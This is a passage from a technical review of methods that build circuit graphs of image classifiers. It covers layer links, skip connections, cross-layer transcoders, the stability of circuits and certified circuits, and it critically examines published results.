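To test the edges, Kim and colleagues removed lower concepts from 100 ImageNet images in a ResNet50, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how fast the alignment fell. They also started with none and added them in the same order. Integrated gradients gave the steepest curves in both directions among the methods they compared.

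Adding back only the concepts with positive scores sometimes raised the alignment above its value in the full approximation, and adding the rest returned it to that value. So some concepts in one layer inhibit concepts in the next, and these effects are large enough to measure. Counting the signs in the Visual Concept Connectome can reveal that such links exist but not how strong they are.

The alignment score depends on the direction of the activations but not their length, so it wouldn't change if removing a concept halved every activation above it. In most of the layers tested, the part that the approximation left out was also between about 46% and 69% as long as the original activations. Kim and colleagues present the graph as a source of plausible explanations and don't claim that it identifies causes.

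Their method also shows that the number of concepts depends heavily on the settings. They fixed it at eight per unit, which gives 2,048 concepts in ResNet50's first layer group and 16,384 in the last. Kowal and colleagues found about ten in the first and three in the last. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the first method uses one set of concepts for every image and Kowal and colleagues' set covers a single class. We can't tell from either count how many concepts the network has.

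### How many units a decision uses

With FLOWIN, which rebuilds each layer's map from a few maps in the layer below, one can count units instead of concepts. Cui and colleagues define a flow's density as the share of a layer's units that the flow selects. They plotted density for two ImageNet classes, cock and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse), in the five pooling layers of VGG16 and in 18 layers of ResNet101.

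In VGG16, the density fell as the layers got deeper. In ResNet101, it fell from each of the four blocks of layers to the next but changed little within a block. Cui and colleagues explain that deep features are more abstract, so a decision needs a smaller share of them.

The shrinking maps may also explain this, because FLOWIN never needs more units than there are positions to match. In VGG16, that limits it to about 10% of the units in the fourth pooling layer and 77% in the third. In the first two, there are more positions than units, so this sets no limit.

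The same reasoning fits the steps in ResNet101, because the size of the maps and the number of units change between blocks but not within them. With images of the usual size, most layers in the third block can use at most 19% of their units, and those in the last block at most about 2%. The limit can't explain the difference between the first two blocks, because both have more positions than units. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by shrinking the maps in every layer to 7 by 7 and choosing the same number of candidate units from each layer.

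A lower share can also mean more units. If a flow used 60% of the 64 units in VGG16's first pooling layer and 10% of the 512 in its last, it would have about 38 units in the first and 51 in the last.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Cui and colleagues also compared the flows of different images. They measured the overlap in each layer by dividing the number of units two flows share by the number that appear in at least one of them. In both networks, the overlap among images of the same class was highest in the first and last layers they examined and lower in between. Between images of cocks and sorrels, it was highest in the first layer of VGG16.

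The proposed explanation is that the first layer detects colours and edges, which most images contain, while the last layer detects features of the class. In the middle layers, images of the same class differ because they show different parts from different angles.

But a flow that uses many units will overlap with any other such flow. Suppose two flows each choose a share p of a layer's units completely at random. A unit is in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p², so the expected overlap is about

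p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

If each flow uses 60% of the units, the overlap expected by chance is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. If each uses 10%, it is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05.

Density is highest in the first layer, so chance must explain part of the high overlap there. Correcting for chance can change how the layers rank. Suppose the measured overlap is 0.6 in the first layer and 0.4 in the last, with the densities above. The first layer's overlap is then (0.6 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43), or 30%, of the way from chance to complete overlap. The last layer's is (0.4 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 37%, so the last layer has the greater similarity after the correction.

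The flows in the last layer are sparse, so chance can't account for their high overlap. The comparison between classes also supports Cui and colleagues' interpretation of that layer. In VGG16's last pooling layer, two images of the same class have more similar flows than two images of different classes. In the first pooling layer, whether the classes match makes almost no difference, as we would expect if general features and chance produce the overlap.

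However, FLOWIN chooses its last-layer units by their importance for the predicted class. For two images labelled "cock", it therefore chooses units by their importance for the same class, which could make the images' flows more alike than the network's activations are.

A smaller test partly avoids this problem. Cui and colleagues used 20 images each of chows, golden retrievers and horses, and tested them on a VGG16 that labels both breeds as "dog". They described each image's flow in the last pooling layer as a list of weights, averaged the lists within each group, and measured the distances between the averages. The two breeds were 0.25 apart, while the horses were 0.39 from one breed and 0.51 from the other. Within each group, the images were on average 0.09 to 0.15 from the group's average. The flows differed between the breeds even though both get the same label, so they reflect more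 than the class.

### Units that rise and fall together

These graphs all start from a class or a prediction, whereas a co-activation graph covers the whole network and links correlated units. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, built such graphs for three image classifiers. They averaged each unit's feature map to get one number per test image, computed Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of units, including the output units for the classes, and kept links with a correlation above 0.3.

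Their largest graph, for a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10, had 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges. The edges connected about 2% of all possible pairs of nodes, and each node had roughly 92 edges on average.

To find structure in the graph, they searched for communities, groups of nodes with more links inside the group than to other nodes. The usual score for such a division is modularity, the share of total link weight inside communities minus the share expected if the links were random. If two communities each have half of the link ends, random links would fall inside a community 50% of the time. If 90% of links do, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

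The search found three communities with a modularity of 0.489. One contained the output units for deer, dog and horse, another contained those for frog, bird and cat, and the third contained those for all four vehicles. Ten runs gave the same division. When Horta and colleagues changed a setting to favour larger communities, the two animal groups merged.

The merged division has the same reported modularity, 0.489. Two communities can't score above 0.5, so a score this high would mean that almost no links run between animals and vehicles, unless there were other communities that contained no classes. This value may be a copy of the first one.

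They also tested whether central units matter, using PageRank, a score that is high for nodes with strong links to other high-scoring nodes. In all three networks, accuracy fell quickly when they removed units with high PageRank first, and stayed stable for longer when they started with those with low PageRank. A simpler score, the sum of a unit's edge weights, picked out important units in MobileNetV2 but unimportant ones in a small network trained on pictures of clothes. This is puzzling, because the two scores usually rank nodes similarly when links have no direction.

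The removal test shows that correlation can help find units that matter, at least with PageRank. It doesn't test the links, which may join units that merely respond to the same images. The communities also don't show how the animal group develops through the network, because Horta and colleagues list the classes in each community but not the layers its units come from.

### Where the classes separate

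A modularity score for each layer can show where classes become distinct. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity*, built a graph for each layer, with images as the nodes. They usually took 500 test images and linked each to the three with the most similar activations in that layer. They used the true classes as the communities, so high modularity meant that most links joined images of the same class.

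Modularity generally rose with depth in VGG and ResNet networks of various sizes. During training, it hardly changed in the early layers, while in the deep layers it rose almost in step with accuracy. Modularity reached a lower peak for adversarial images that fooled the network than for normal images.

In very deep networks trained on simple datasets, the curve stopped rising or dipped over a series of layers. Lu and colleagues suspected that these layers were redundant. They removed up to six of them from VGG19, retrained the rest, and found similar accuracy on CIFAR-10. Removing layers this way from a ResNet56 cut computation by 60.3%, and accuracy after retraining was 93.38%, compared with 93.27% before. The network clearly didn't need the removed layers once it had been retrained, but the original network may still have relied on them.

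Removing a layer reduced accuracy more when that layer had raised modularity more. In a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, removing a layer that raised modularity by 0.01 lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and removing one that raised it by 0.16 lowered accuracy by 0.57 points. On the harder CIFAR-100, rises of 0.08 and 0.26 corresponded to losses of 0.37 and 2.11 points. In these examples, the loss grew more than proportionally with the rise in modularity, although Lu and colleagues call the relationship proportional.

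### Where the results agree

The best-supported finding is that differences between classes emerge mainly in the later layers. Lu and colleagues find this in the similarity of images, and Cui and colleagues in the choice of units. Hu and colleagues' class subnetworks and Hamblin and colleagues' terrier and cylinder circuits also support it. These methods have little in common, so a flaw in one is unlikely to explain all the results.

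Researchers also agree reasonably well that similar classes share more of the network. MobileNetV2's communities separate animals from vehicles, and the flows for two breeds of dog are more similar to each other than to those for horses. Hu and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect in the subnetworks for classes that VGG16 confuses.

The evidence that a decision passes through fewer and fewer nodes is weaker than it looks, because the methods contribute to the fall with depth in both the concept counts and FLOWIN's densities. The two measures are also different, since the concept counts are numbers of clusters and the densities are shares of units.

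The results disagree on whether links between layers get stronger towards the end of the network. The trend varies with the network and the number of layers in the graph, and the only clear jump occurs where the measure also changes. Researchers could test this by selecting the same number of units in every layer of one network, zeroing them one at a time, and recording how much the selected units in the next layer change relative to their usual activation.

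## What is missed when only neighbouring layers are linked?

Unlike VGG16, a ResNet is not a simple chain of layers. It consists of blocks of two or three convolutional layers, and a skip connection carries each block's input past these layers and adds it to their result. If x is a unit's value on entering the block and F is what the block's own layers compute for the unit with the same number, the output is

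ReLU(x + F)

When a block keeps the size and number of the feature maps, unit 7 of its input goes to unit 7 of its output. The number therefore refers to the same channel throughout a series of such blocks, so an early block can affect a late one without going through the convolutional layers in between.

### When the strongest link is a copy

Suppose channel 7 has a value of 5 when it enters a block, and the block's layers add 0.4, so it leaves at 5.4. The 0.4 comes from other channels, with 0.3 from a unit that detects curves and 0.1 from a unit that detects dark edges. Zeroing channel 7 on entry lowers the output by 93%, from 5.4 to 0.4, while zeroing the curve unit lowers it by only 0.3.

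A graph between block outputs, like those *Granular Concept Circuits* builds for ResNets, then has a thick edge from unit 7 in one block's output to unit 7 in the next, and a thin edge from the curve unit. A cut-off may well remove the thin edge, even though it is part of what the block computes and the thick edge is only a copy.

A copy can also hide an effect with the opposite sign. Suppose that, through the block's layers, the other channels contribute 1.4 and channel 7 contributes −1, for the same total of 0.4. Zeroing channel 7 now lowers the result from 5.4 to 1.4. The graph shows a strong positive link, although channel 7's contribution through the block's layers is negative.

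In *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2024) investigated how common copying is by generating two images for each channel, one that strongly activates the incoming part and one that strongly activates the computed part. The "mix ratio" is the channel's output for the first image divided by its output for the second. A high ratio means the channel mainly carries its input forward, a ratio near 1 means it combines both parts, and a low ratio means the block has largely replaced the old feature with a new one.

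Most blocks that keep the size of the feature maps had a wide range of ratios, but in the last block every ratio was below 0.25. Replacement also dominated in the blocks that shrink the maps. A plain copy is impossible there because the number of channels doubles, so the skip connection includes a convolution. A shared channel index is therefore poor evidence that two units have the same meaning.

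### Giving the computed part its own node

Researchers can avoid the problem by having each node represent only what its block computes, and treating the skip connections as routes between nodes. Suppose block A computes 5 for one channel, block B adds 0.4 and block C adds 0.6, for a total of 6. If a unit in block D has a weight of 2 on this channel, it receives 12. A graph that links only neighbouring block outputs attributes all 12 to block C. With separate nodes, 10 comes from A, 0.8 from B and 1.2 from C, so the strongest edge runs from A to D, skipping B and C.

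This division is exact only while the sums stay positive. If block B had computed −6, the sum would have been −1, and ReLU would have set it to zero, erasing the 5 from block A.

Sometimes the addition itself is useful. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) looked for channels whose incoming part responds to a small version of a pattern, such as a cylinder, and whose computed part responds to a larger version. Their sum responds to both. About 18% of the channels in each of two middle blocks met the criteria. A graph that links block outputs would show such a channel being copied forward for a small cylinder and receiving links from other channels for a large one, but would not show that it combines the two sizes.

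Longon then replaced these channels' activations with their averages and tested the network on photographs enlarged by various amounts. Compared with ablating the same number of other channels, this did slightly more damage on enlarged photographs than on normal ones at every size tested. Longon calls the findings tentative. The criteria use generated images, so some of the channels may not behave this way on photographs.

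### Omitted layers and parallel branches

Some graphs include only a few layers, such as the four-layer concept graphs of Kowal and colleagues. An edge across omitted layers combines the effects of all the routes between its two ends. These effects can cancel, as they did for the fine-texture unit in InceptionV1. The graph then has no edge there, although removing one of the intermediate units would change the later unit's input.

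The influence a graph misses also depends on where its nodes are. Everything that travels through a ResNet passes through each block's output, so a graph between block outputs may hide the steps inside each block but still includes the overall influence. If the nodes are units inside the blocks, some of the influence bypasses them through the skip connections, and a graph that links only neighbouring layers leaves it out.

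InceptionV1 has no skip connections, but each of its modules splits into four parallel branches. One has a single 1×1 convolution, two have a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 or 5×5 one, and the last has a pooling layer followed by a 1×1 convolution. The module concatenates the branches' outputs. Two units in the same output can therefore be one or two convolutional layers away from the previous module, and a unit halfway along the 3×3 branch comes neither before nor after one in the 5×5 branch.

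Methods such as ACDC delete edges one at a time. If two branches carry the same information, the method can delete the one it tests first but then has to keep the other. The final graph shows only one of the two routes, and which one depends on the arbitrary order of testing.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) simplifies the layer order by treating each module as one layer. It describes a circuit where features for animals facing left and right lead to a feature for animal faces, and then to features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs. At each step, the features depend mainly on units in the 5×5 branch. This suggests that the 5×5 branches of successive modules work together, but one circuit is little evidence for a general rule.

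### Testing links between any two layers

Vision transformers have skip connections throughout. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers use as input, so any component can directly affect any later one. Żukowska and colleagues allow all these links in their circuits, whose nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons.

Combining the inputs of all the attention heads in a layer into one node limits the number of edges. For ViT-B, which has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one block of neurons, this leaves 2,041 possible edges. Of these, 1,596 skip at least one whole layer, so a graph that links only neighbouring layers would exclude 78% of them before any testing.

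For each class, Żukowska and colleagues used 128 photographs that the network classified correctly, along with their copies without the object. A node's input in the test is

inputᵥ = Σᵤ [kᵤ · rᵤ(photograph) + (1 − kᵤ) · rᵤ(copy)]

Here rᵤ is what an earlier node u adds to the residual stream, and kᵤ is 1 if the circuit keeps the link and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three links contribute 3, 1 and 0.5 for the photograph and 0.2, 1 and 0.4 for the copy. Keeping all three gives an input of 4.5. Keeping only the first and using the copy's values for the other two gives 3 + 1 + 0.4 = 4.4, so the other two carry almost no information about the object.

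The method removes links one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the class logit. In ViT-B, the resulting circuits had nearly perfect accuracy on images of their own class with fewer than 10% of the links. The best alternative, which estimates each link's effect with integrated gradients, needed about ten times as many links for similar accuracy. The simpler gradient estimate of Syed and colleagues did little better than random selection, so it may be a poor way to shorten the list of links before ablation.

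Żukowska and colleagues went beyond accuracy on a single class by merging the circuits for two classes and testing them on images of both. They report that the merged circuits can tell the classes apart.

The aim of another experiment was to stop CLIP from matching harmless photographs with captions that mention weapons. Weakening its circuits for weapons lowered the error rate from 11.68% to about 5%. Weakening random links lowered it to about 9%, so roughly two-fifths of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

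Removing links one at a time can also leave unnecessary ones in the graph. If one link adds 2 to a node and another subtracts 2, removing either changes the result, but removing both does not. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that one-at-a-time removal can stop at a circuit that would still work if several of its parts were removed together. Skip connections make such pairs likely, because a block can cancel a feature that the skip connection carries forward.

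### Cross-layer transcoders

Another approach replaces parts of the network with features that can act on several layers at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed it for language models. As Chen and colleagues later did for images, they trained a second network to imitate part of the model, in this case its blocks of neurons. In their version, called a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones:

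ŷₗ = Σₖ Wₖ→ₗ aₖ, for all k ≤ l

Here aₖ holds the activations of the features in layer k, Wₖ→ₗ holds their weights on layer l, and ŷₗ approximates the output of layer l's block. Training rewards a close match to that output and penalises active features. If the model carries the same information through ten layers, a single feature can represent it, whereas separate features for each layer might form a chain of ten copies.

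When the transcoder replaced all the blocks of neurons in an 18-layer model, the most likely next word stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts that were easy for the model. To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back as extra nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine which words exchange information, and the factors that rescale activations, keeping both at their original values. The outputs match exactly only because of these corrections, so the match does not show that the two models work the same way.

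The result is an attribution graph, in which the weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is

Aₛ→ₜ = aₛ · wₛ→ₜ

where wₛ→ₜ sums the effects of all direct routes, including those through skip connections. Suppose s has an activation of 3 and contributes to two layers below t, and these contributions have weights of 0.5 and 0.2 on t. The edge is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation function.

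Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph, typically removing 90% of the nodes and losing 20% of the behaviour it explains. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The edges were checked by changing features in the original model. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had one path from the name and another from "sport", both leading to "basketball". Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the basketball logit and a smaller one on the other path's features, as the graph predicted. The tests kept attention patterns frozen, so they can't detect influence that works by changing those patterns.

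### What carries over to convolutional networks

Researchers have applied transcoders to image models, but mainly to transformers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained them on CLIP. When they replaced every block of neurons in one model with transcoders, accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet fell from 80.42% to 68.90%. Accuracy stayed at about 80% when they made the replacement only for the summary token, the part of the representation that CLIP uses for its answer.

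They also measured which layers' features contribute to each imitated output. For image patches, these were mostly features of the same layer, while for the summary token they came from many layers. Removing the largest contribution to the last block lowered accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the four largest contributions preserved accuracy. The ranking was less informative on CIFAR-100, where keeping only the four largest lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the largest one. These results concern whole layers, so they do not show which features depend on which.

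In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for a model that answers questions about images. They used a separate transcoder for each layer of the language part, so the graphs do not trace how the image encoder recognises anything.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have built a cross-layer transcoder for a convolutional network or tested the links between all its blocks. Hadad and colleagues come closest with circuits for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Their diagrams include skip connections, but their method selects units instead of links. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a transcoder whose features can depend on neighbouring positions in a feature map, as a convolutional network would require, but it covers only one layer at a time.

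The pairs of images carry over directly, and so does the patching formula, because a convolutional layer also adds up its inputs before ReLU. Attribution graphs would be simpler in one respect, since an ordinary ResNet has no attention patterns to freeze and its batch normalisation uses fixed values after training. But the ReLU after each addition would need freezing, and the method would have to handle changes in map size and channel count for any feature that acts across blocks.

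The number of links is a bigger obstacle. The block outputs of ResNet50 have about 17 million pairs of units in neighbouring blocks and 104 million across all pairs of blocks, far too many to test individually. Researchers could start by treating each of the 16 blocks as one node, which gives 153 possible edges when the first layer and the classifier are included. They could then split only the most important blocks into units.

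## Would other images or a slightly altered network give the same graph?

Usually, only part of the graph would be the same. Żukowska and colleagues built 20 circuits for each of ten ImageNet classes in vision transformers, using a different sample of 128 photographs each time. The overlap between circuits of the same class (shared links divided by all links in either circuit) was between 0.6 and 0.8. At that overlap, two circuits with 100 links each would share between 75 and 89 of them.

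About a third of the links (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the circuits for a class. Links that start at attention heads, which convolutional networks don't have, were the least stable.

### Small differences in scores, large differences in graphs

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) traces the instability to three steps that most methods share: scoring each link or unit on single examples, averaging the scores over a dataset, and applying a cut-off. The scores vary from one example to the next, so the averages depend on which examples are in the dataset. The cut-off can then turn a small difference between averages into a different graph.

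Suppose a method keeps the two highest-scoring units for "crocodile". On one set of photographs, the average scores are 5 for scales, 3.1 for teeth and 2.9 for water. A second set has more photographs taken in rivers, and the averages are 5, 2.8 and 3.2. No average has changed by more than about 10%, but the method now keeps water instead of teeth. The two circuits share one of the three units that appear in either, an overlap of 0.33.

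Méloux and colleagues measured the variation in small language models. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a link's exact effect was often close to half the mean. If the same were true of a unit in an image classifier, its average effect over 50 photographs would have a standard error of about 7% of the mean, which could easily reorder units near the cut-off. When the effect was estimated from gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which would double the standard error or more.

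Méloux and colleagues then rebuilt the circuits from 100 resampled datasets, each as large as the original but with some examples repeated and others left out. The overlap between circuits averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8.

A network may also link a concept to its label through more than one set of units. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits in language models. Photographs of tench from the side and of tench held by anglers may likewise activate different circuits, so the mix of photographs would affect which units pass the cut-off. The paper also presents a scoring method that gives more stable circuits when the examples change, with about the same accuracy as the older method.

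Żukowska and colleagues interpret the partial overlap as redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can each perform the same function. But the overlap rose steadily as they increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128, which suggests that noise in the averages causes at least some of the mismatch.

An experiment in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives better evidence for redundancy. It kept the language model and the examples the same and changed only the random starting point of the search. For one task, 20 runs produced circuits averaging about 2,300 links. Together the circuits used 11,112 different links, only 50 of which appeared in all 20 circuits. Pairs of circuits overlapped by about 20%, compared with about 4% expected by chance for circuits of this size.

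### How settings change the graph

Changing the method's settings can matter more than changing the examples. For one task, Méloux and colleagues ran variants of the same method on a language model with a billion parameters. One variant produced a circuit of 28 links and another produced one of 10. The two circuits shared only three links, an overlap of 0.086, though circuits of those sizes could overlap by up to 0.36. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of the examples, so this test doesn't favor either one.

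The graph also depends on the type of intervention. Disrupting two redundant routes one at a time finds neither, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that restoring them one at a time in a disrupted network finds both. If the output needs two parts together, disrupting them one at a time finds both, while restoring them one at a time finds neither.

Researchers often choose the cut-off by hand. Żukowska and colleagues set a separate one for each class, and in one of their models it was almost four times as high for standard poodles as for miniature poodles. If one breed's graph has more links than the other's, the difference may come from the cut-off rather than from how the network recognises the two breeds.

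A higher cut-off also makes a graph smaller, which lowers the overlap expected by chance. The chance overlap is 0.54 for two random circuits that each keep 70% of the units, but 0.18 for two that keep 30%. An overlap of 0.6 would therefore be weak evidence of stability for the larger circuits and good evidence for the smaller ones.

### Keeping only units that are chosen almost every time

Anani and colleagues developed a procedure that can make an existing discovery method more stable. For each class in a ResNet-101, they started with 50 images and did the following:

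1. Delete each image with a probability of 0.6, which leaves 20 on average.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining images.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the method chooses each unit.
4. Certify a unit as "in" if the method chooses it more than 95% of the time, and as "out" if the method leaves it out more than 95% of the time. For all other units, abstain.

The certified circuit contains only the units certified as in. The 95% refers to the true probability, so the observed share has to be slightly higher to allow for sampling error and for testing 3,840 candidate units at once. In practice, the method has to choose a unit in about 98% of the 1,000 samples to certify it as in.

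Running the discovery method 1,000 times would take about 17 minutes per class. But an image's score doesn't depend on which other images are in the sample, so a program can compute each score once and reuse it. This reduces the time to 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for an ordinary circuit.

### How many changed images the guarantee covers

The theorem says that, with at least 99.9% confidence, every certified unit keeps its status if someone makes up to r edits to the image set. An edit adds, removes or replaces one image. If τ is the threshold and p the deletion rate, then

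r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is log 0.55 / log 0.6, or 1.17, so r = 1. By default, the guarantee therefore covers one changed image out of 50.

The formula follows from how often an edit can change the result. Replacing one photograph has no effect in 60% of the samples, because the procedure deletes that photograph from them anyway. In the worst case, the replacement changes the result in all the other samples, and a unit's share of the votes falls by 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority.

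With r edits, the procedure deletes all the affected images in a share pʳ of the samples, so a unit can lose at most 1 − pʳ of the votes. It keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

Solving this for r gives the formula. With two edits at the default settings, a unit could lose 0.64 of the votes and be left with 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one edit.

A higher deletion rate gives a larger radius but leaves fewer images for the discovery method, as the table shows for τ = 0.95.

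| Deletion rate | Radius | Images left from 50 (average) | Images left from 1,000 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 0.5 | 10 |

At a deletion rate of 0.99, about 60% of the samples from a set of 50 images would be empty. When Anani and colleagues used sets of 50, accuracy fell noticeably at radii of 11 and 59. With 1,000 images per class, circuits with a radius of 59 were more accurate than ordinary ones on all the image collections they tried, but the guarantee still covers only about 6% of the images.

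The theorem is also slightly stronger than its proof supports. The proof shows that a certified unit keeps its majority, but staying in the circuit takes more than 95% of the votes. Suppose the method chooses a unit in every sample, and someone adds an unusual image that pushes the unit below the cut-off in every sample that includes the image. At the default deletion rate, 40% of the samples include it, so the unit's share falls to 60%. The guarantee rules out a switch from "in" to "out", but the procedure would abstain, and the unit would drop out of the circuit after a single edit.

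For ResNets, the procedure certifies only units. The circuit then includes every link between certified units, so the guarantee doesn't show which of these links matter. Anani and colleagues did certify links in GPT-2 small, where the underlying method scores them.

### Accuracy and overlap on ResNet-101

Replacing all 50 images with new photographs of the same class goes far beyond the guarantee, so the evidence for that case comes from experiments. Anani and colleagues ran a sufficiency test on each circuit with images of its own class, averaged the results over 100 ImageNet classes, and repeated the test on four other image collections. The baseline is the same discovery method without certification. The table gives the accuracy at the best circuit size for each collection, with the share of units kept in brackets.

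| Images | Whole network | Baseline circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C: blurred images | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O: objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

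On ImageNet, the certified circuits were more accurate than the baseline and had about half as many units. That test used the same 50 images per class that were used to discover the circuits, so it doesn't measure performance on new photographs, but the tests on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV do.

Combining many runs explains only part of the improvement. As a control, Anani and colleagues kept every unit that appeared in more than half of the same 1,000 samples. This did better than the baseline but much worse than certification. The improvement also depends on the network and on how the discovery method scores units. In a vision transformer, certified and baseline circuits differed by at most about two percentage points. The table's results for ResNet-101 are for units ranked by a gradient-based relevance score. When units in the same network were ranked by activation instead, certification raised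 ImageNet accuracy only from 80% to 82%.

To test stability, the researchers built new circuits from each of the other collections and compared them with the ImageNet circuits. The certified circuits had a higher median overlap than the baseline ones. Their overlap also varied less between classes, except on ImageNet-O, where it varied widely for both methods. This is good evidence that certification makes circuits more stable when the images change, although some of the circuit still changes.

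The researchers also repeated the certification 40 times with different random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.973. The seeds determine which images the procedure deletes, so the result shows that 1,000 samples are enough. The baseline doesn't delete images at random, so it would presumably score 1 in the same test.

### A circuit that always answers "crocodile"

The accuracy figures have the same serious weakness as those for the class subnetworks of Hu and colleagues. A crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%, and the paper reports no test on images from other classes, even in its appendix.

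The results for ImageNet-A make this a practical concern. The whole network classifies only 7% of these images correctly, while a circuit made from a third of its units reaches 94%. The circuit contains no information that the whole network lacks, but it omits many of the units that support competing answers. Removing those units would raise accuracy on crocodiles whether the circuit recognises them better or just answers "crocodile" more often.

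ImageNet-O provides a partial test, and the result doesn't favour the circuits. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes building the collection by removing every image that belonged to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then keeping the images that a ResNet-50 still confidently assigned to one of those classes. The dataset-hosting website Hugging Face lists ImageNet-O under 200 of the class names, so an image listed under "goldfish" shows something other than a goldfish. If Anani and colleagues counted these names as the correct answers, as their accuracy figures imply, the certified circuits gave these wrong labels to 98% of the images, compared with 81% for the whole network.

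The result suggests that the circuits are no better than the whole network at rejecting lookalikes, and probably worse. It doesn't show that a goldfish circuit would accept a photograph of a lorry, because the images were chosen to fool a similar network.

A better test would add images of other classes and calculate

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of crocodiles accepted + share of other images rejected)

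A circuit that accepts 94% of crocodiles but rejects only 10% of other images has a balanced accuracy of 52%, about the same as guessing. If it rejected 90% of other images, its balanced accuracy would be 92%. Żukowska and colleagues' test of merged circuits comes closer to measuring balanced accuracy, because a circuit for two classes that always gave the same answer would be right only half the time. But the test leaves out the other 998 classes, so a merged circuit for tench and churches might still label a parachute as one or the other.

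### Stable units that have nothing to do with the object

Anani and colleagues also found that, for "digital watch", the certified units responded mainly to watch faces and dials, while many of the units on which the procedure abstained responded to hands and wrists. They conclude that certification removes spurious cues, which is plausible for cues that appear in only some of the images.

A cue that appears in nearly every image is stable. If almost all photographs of tench showed an angler's hands, the discovery method would choose the hand unit in almost every sample, and the procedure would certify it as stable. Replacing one photograph wouldn't change this result, but switching to a new set of photographs of tench under water might.

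Leaving out an unstable unit also isn't always right. If the network uses the wrist to recognise a watch in some photographs, the wrist unit is part of how it reaches those decisions. A circuit without that unit may describe the concept "digital watch" better but describe what the network does less accurately. Someone trying to explain a mistake on one photograph may need the unit that certification removed.

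### Altering a network to change its circuits

Altering the network can also change the graph. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) briefly retrained networks to change what researchers see when they inspect them, while keeping the outputs as close as possible to the originals. Most of their experiments used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and they found circuits with the pruning method of Hamblin and colleagues.

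The first alteration changed the pictures that people use to interpret units. After retraining, different photographs activated the units in a layer most strongly, and the images generated to activate those units also changed. Most of the generated images now looked alike, although AlexNet's accuracy had fallen only from 56.5% to about 56%. A similar alteration reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3% to 79.6%.

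The circuits changed much less. In the published examples, at least half of the most important units in each earlier layer remained. When the researchers pruned one altered circuit to 30%, the image generated for its final unit again looked like the original. Checking the circuit can therefore reveal this kind of alteration, which someone looking only at the images would miss.

The second alteration targeted the circuits themselves. Nanfack and colleagues retrained AlexNet separately for ten units in each of three layers. Each time, they lowered the scores of the parts that had ranked highest in the chosen unit's circuit, while keeping the unit's generated image similar. The new rankings correlated only weakly with the old ones, except in the chosen unit's layer, and accuracy again hardly changed. The circuits drawn before and after retraining contained largely different units, and both looked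 plausible.

This could mean that the alteration made the discovery method produce a wrong graph, or that the network now computes the unit's response in a different way and the new graph is correct. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because new circuits that kept more than about half of the parts reproduced the unit's original responses as well as the old ones had. But circuits that large may still contain many of the original parts. A more direct test would be to remove the originally important parts from the altered network. If the unit stopped responding normally, the network would still depend on those parts, and the new graph would be misleading.

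Changing many circuits at once was harder. When Nanfack and colleagues targeted 30 units together, the rank correlation with the original scores stayed at about 0.6, and accuracy was 55.8%. One of the two circuits they show from this experiment barely changed. The results show that networks with similar accuracy can have different circuits, but these networks were altered on purpose, so we can't infer from them how much a circuit would change in ordinary retraining.

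### Retrained copies of a network

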